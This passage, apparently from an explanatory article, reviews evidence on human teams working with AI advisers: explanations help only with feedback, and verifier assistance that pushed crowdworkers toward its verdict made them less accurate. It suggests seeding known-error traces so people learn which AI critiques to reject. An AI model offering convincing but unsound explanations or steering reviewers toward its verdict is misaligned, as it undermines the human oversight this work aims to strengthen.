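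Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31. With both, they did better by 0.30, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. A plausible reason is that people can't tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one until they have seen some convincing explanations turn out to be wrong.

The evidence is only suggestive. Just 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment compared the same task with and without feedback. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

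As the crowdworkers in the fact-checking experiment got better at the task with practice, the verifier's evidence stopped helping them, and the versions of the assistance that pushed them toward its verdict made them less accurate. An arrangement that works in the first week may therefore need retesting a few months later, or whenever a new verifier replaces the old one.

People who check real proofs or code also get feedback slowly or not at all, because nobody knows which of the traces they passed were faulty. A team can supply feedback by mixing traces with known errors into the normal queue, including some errors that the critic misses, along with some clean traces that it wrongly flags. The team can then tell people which critiques they should have rejected.
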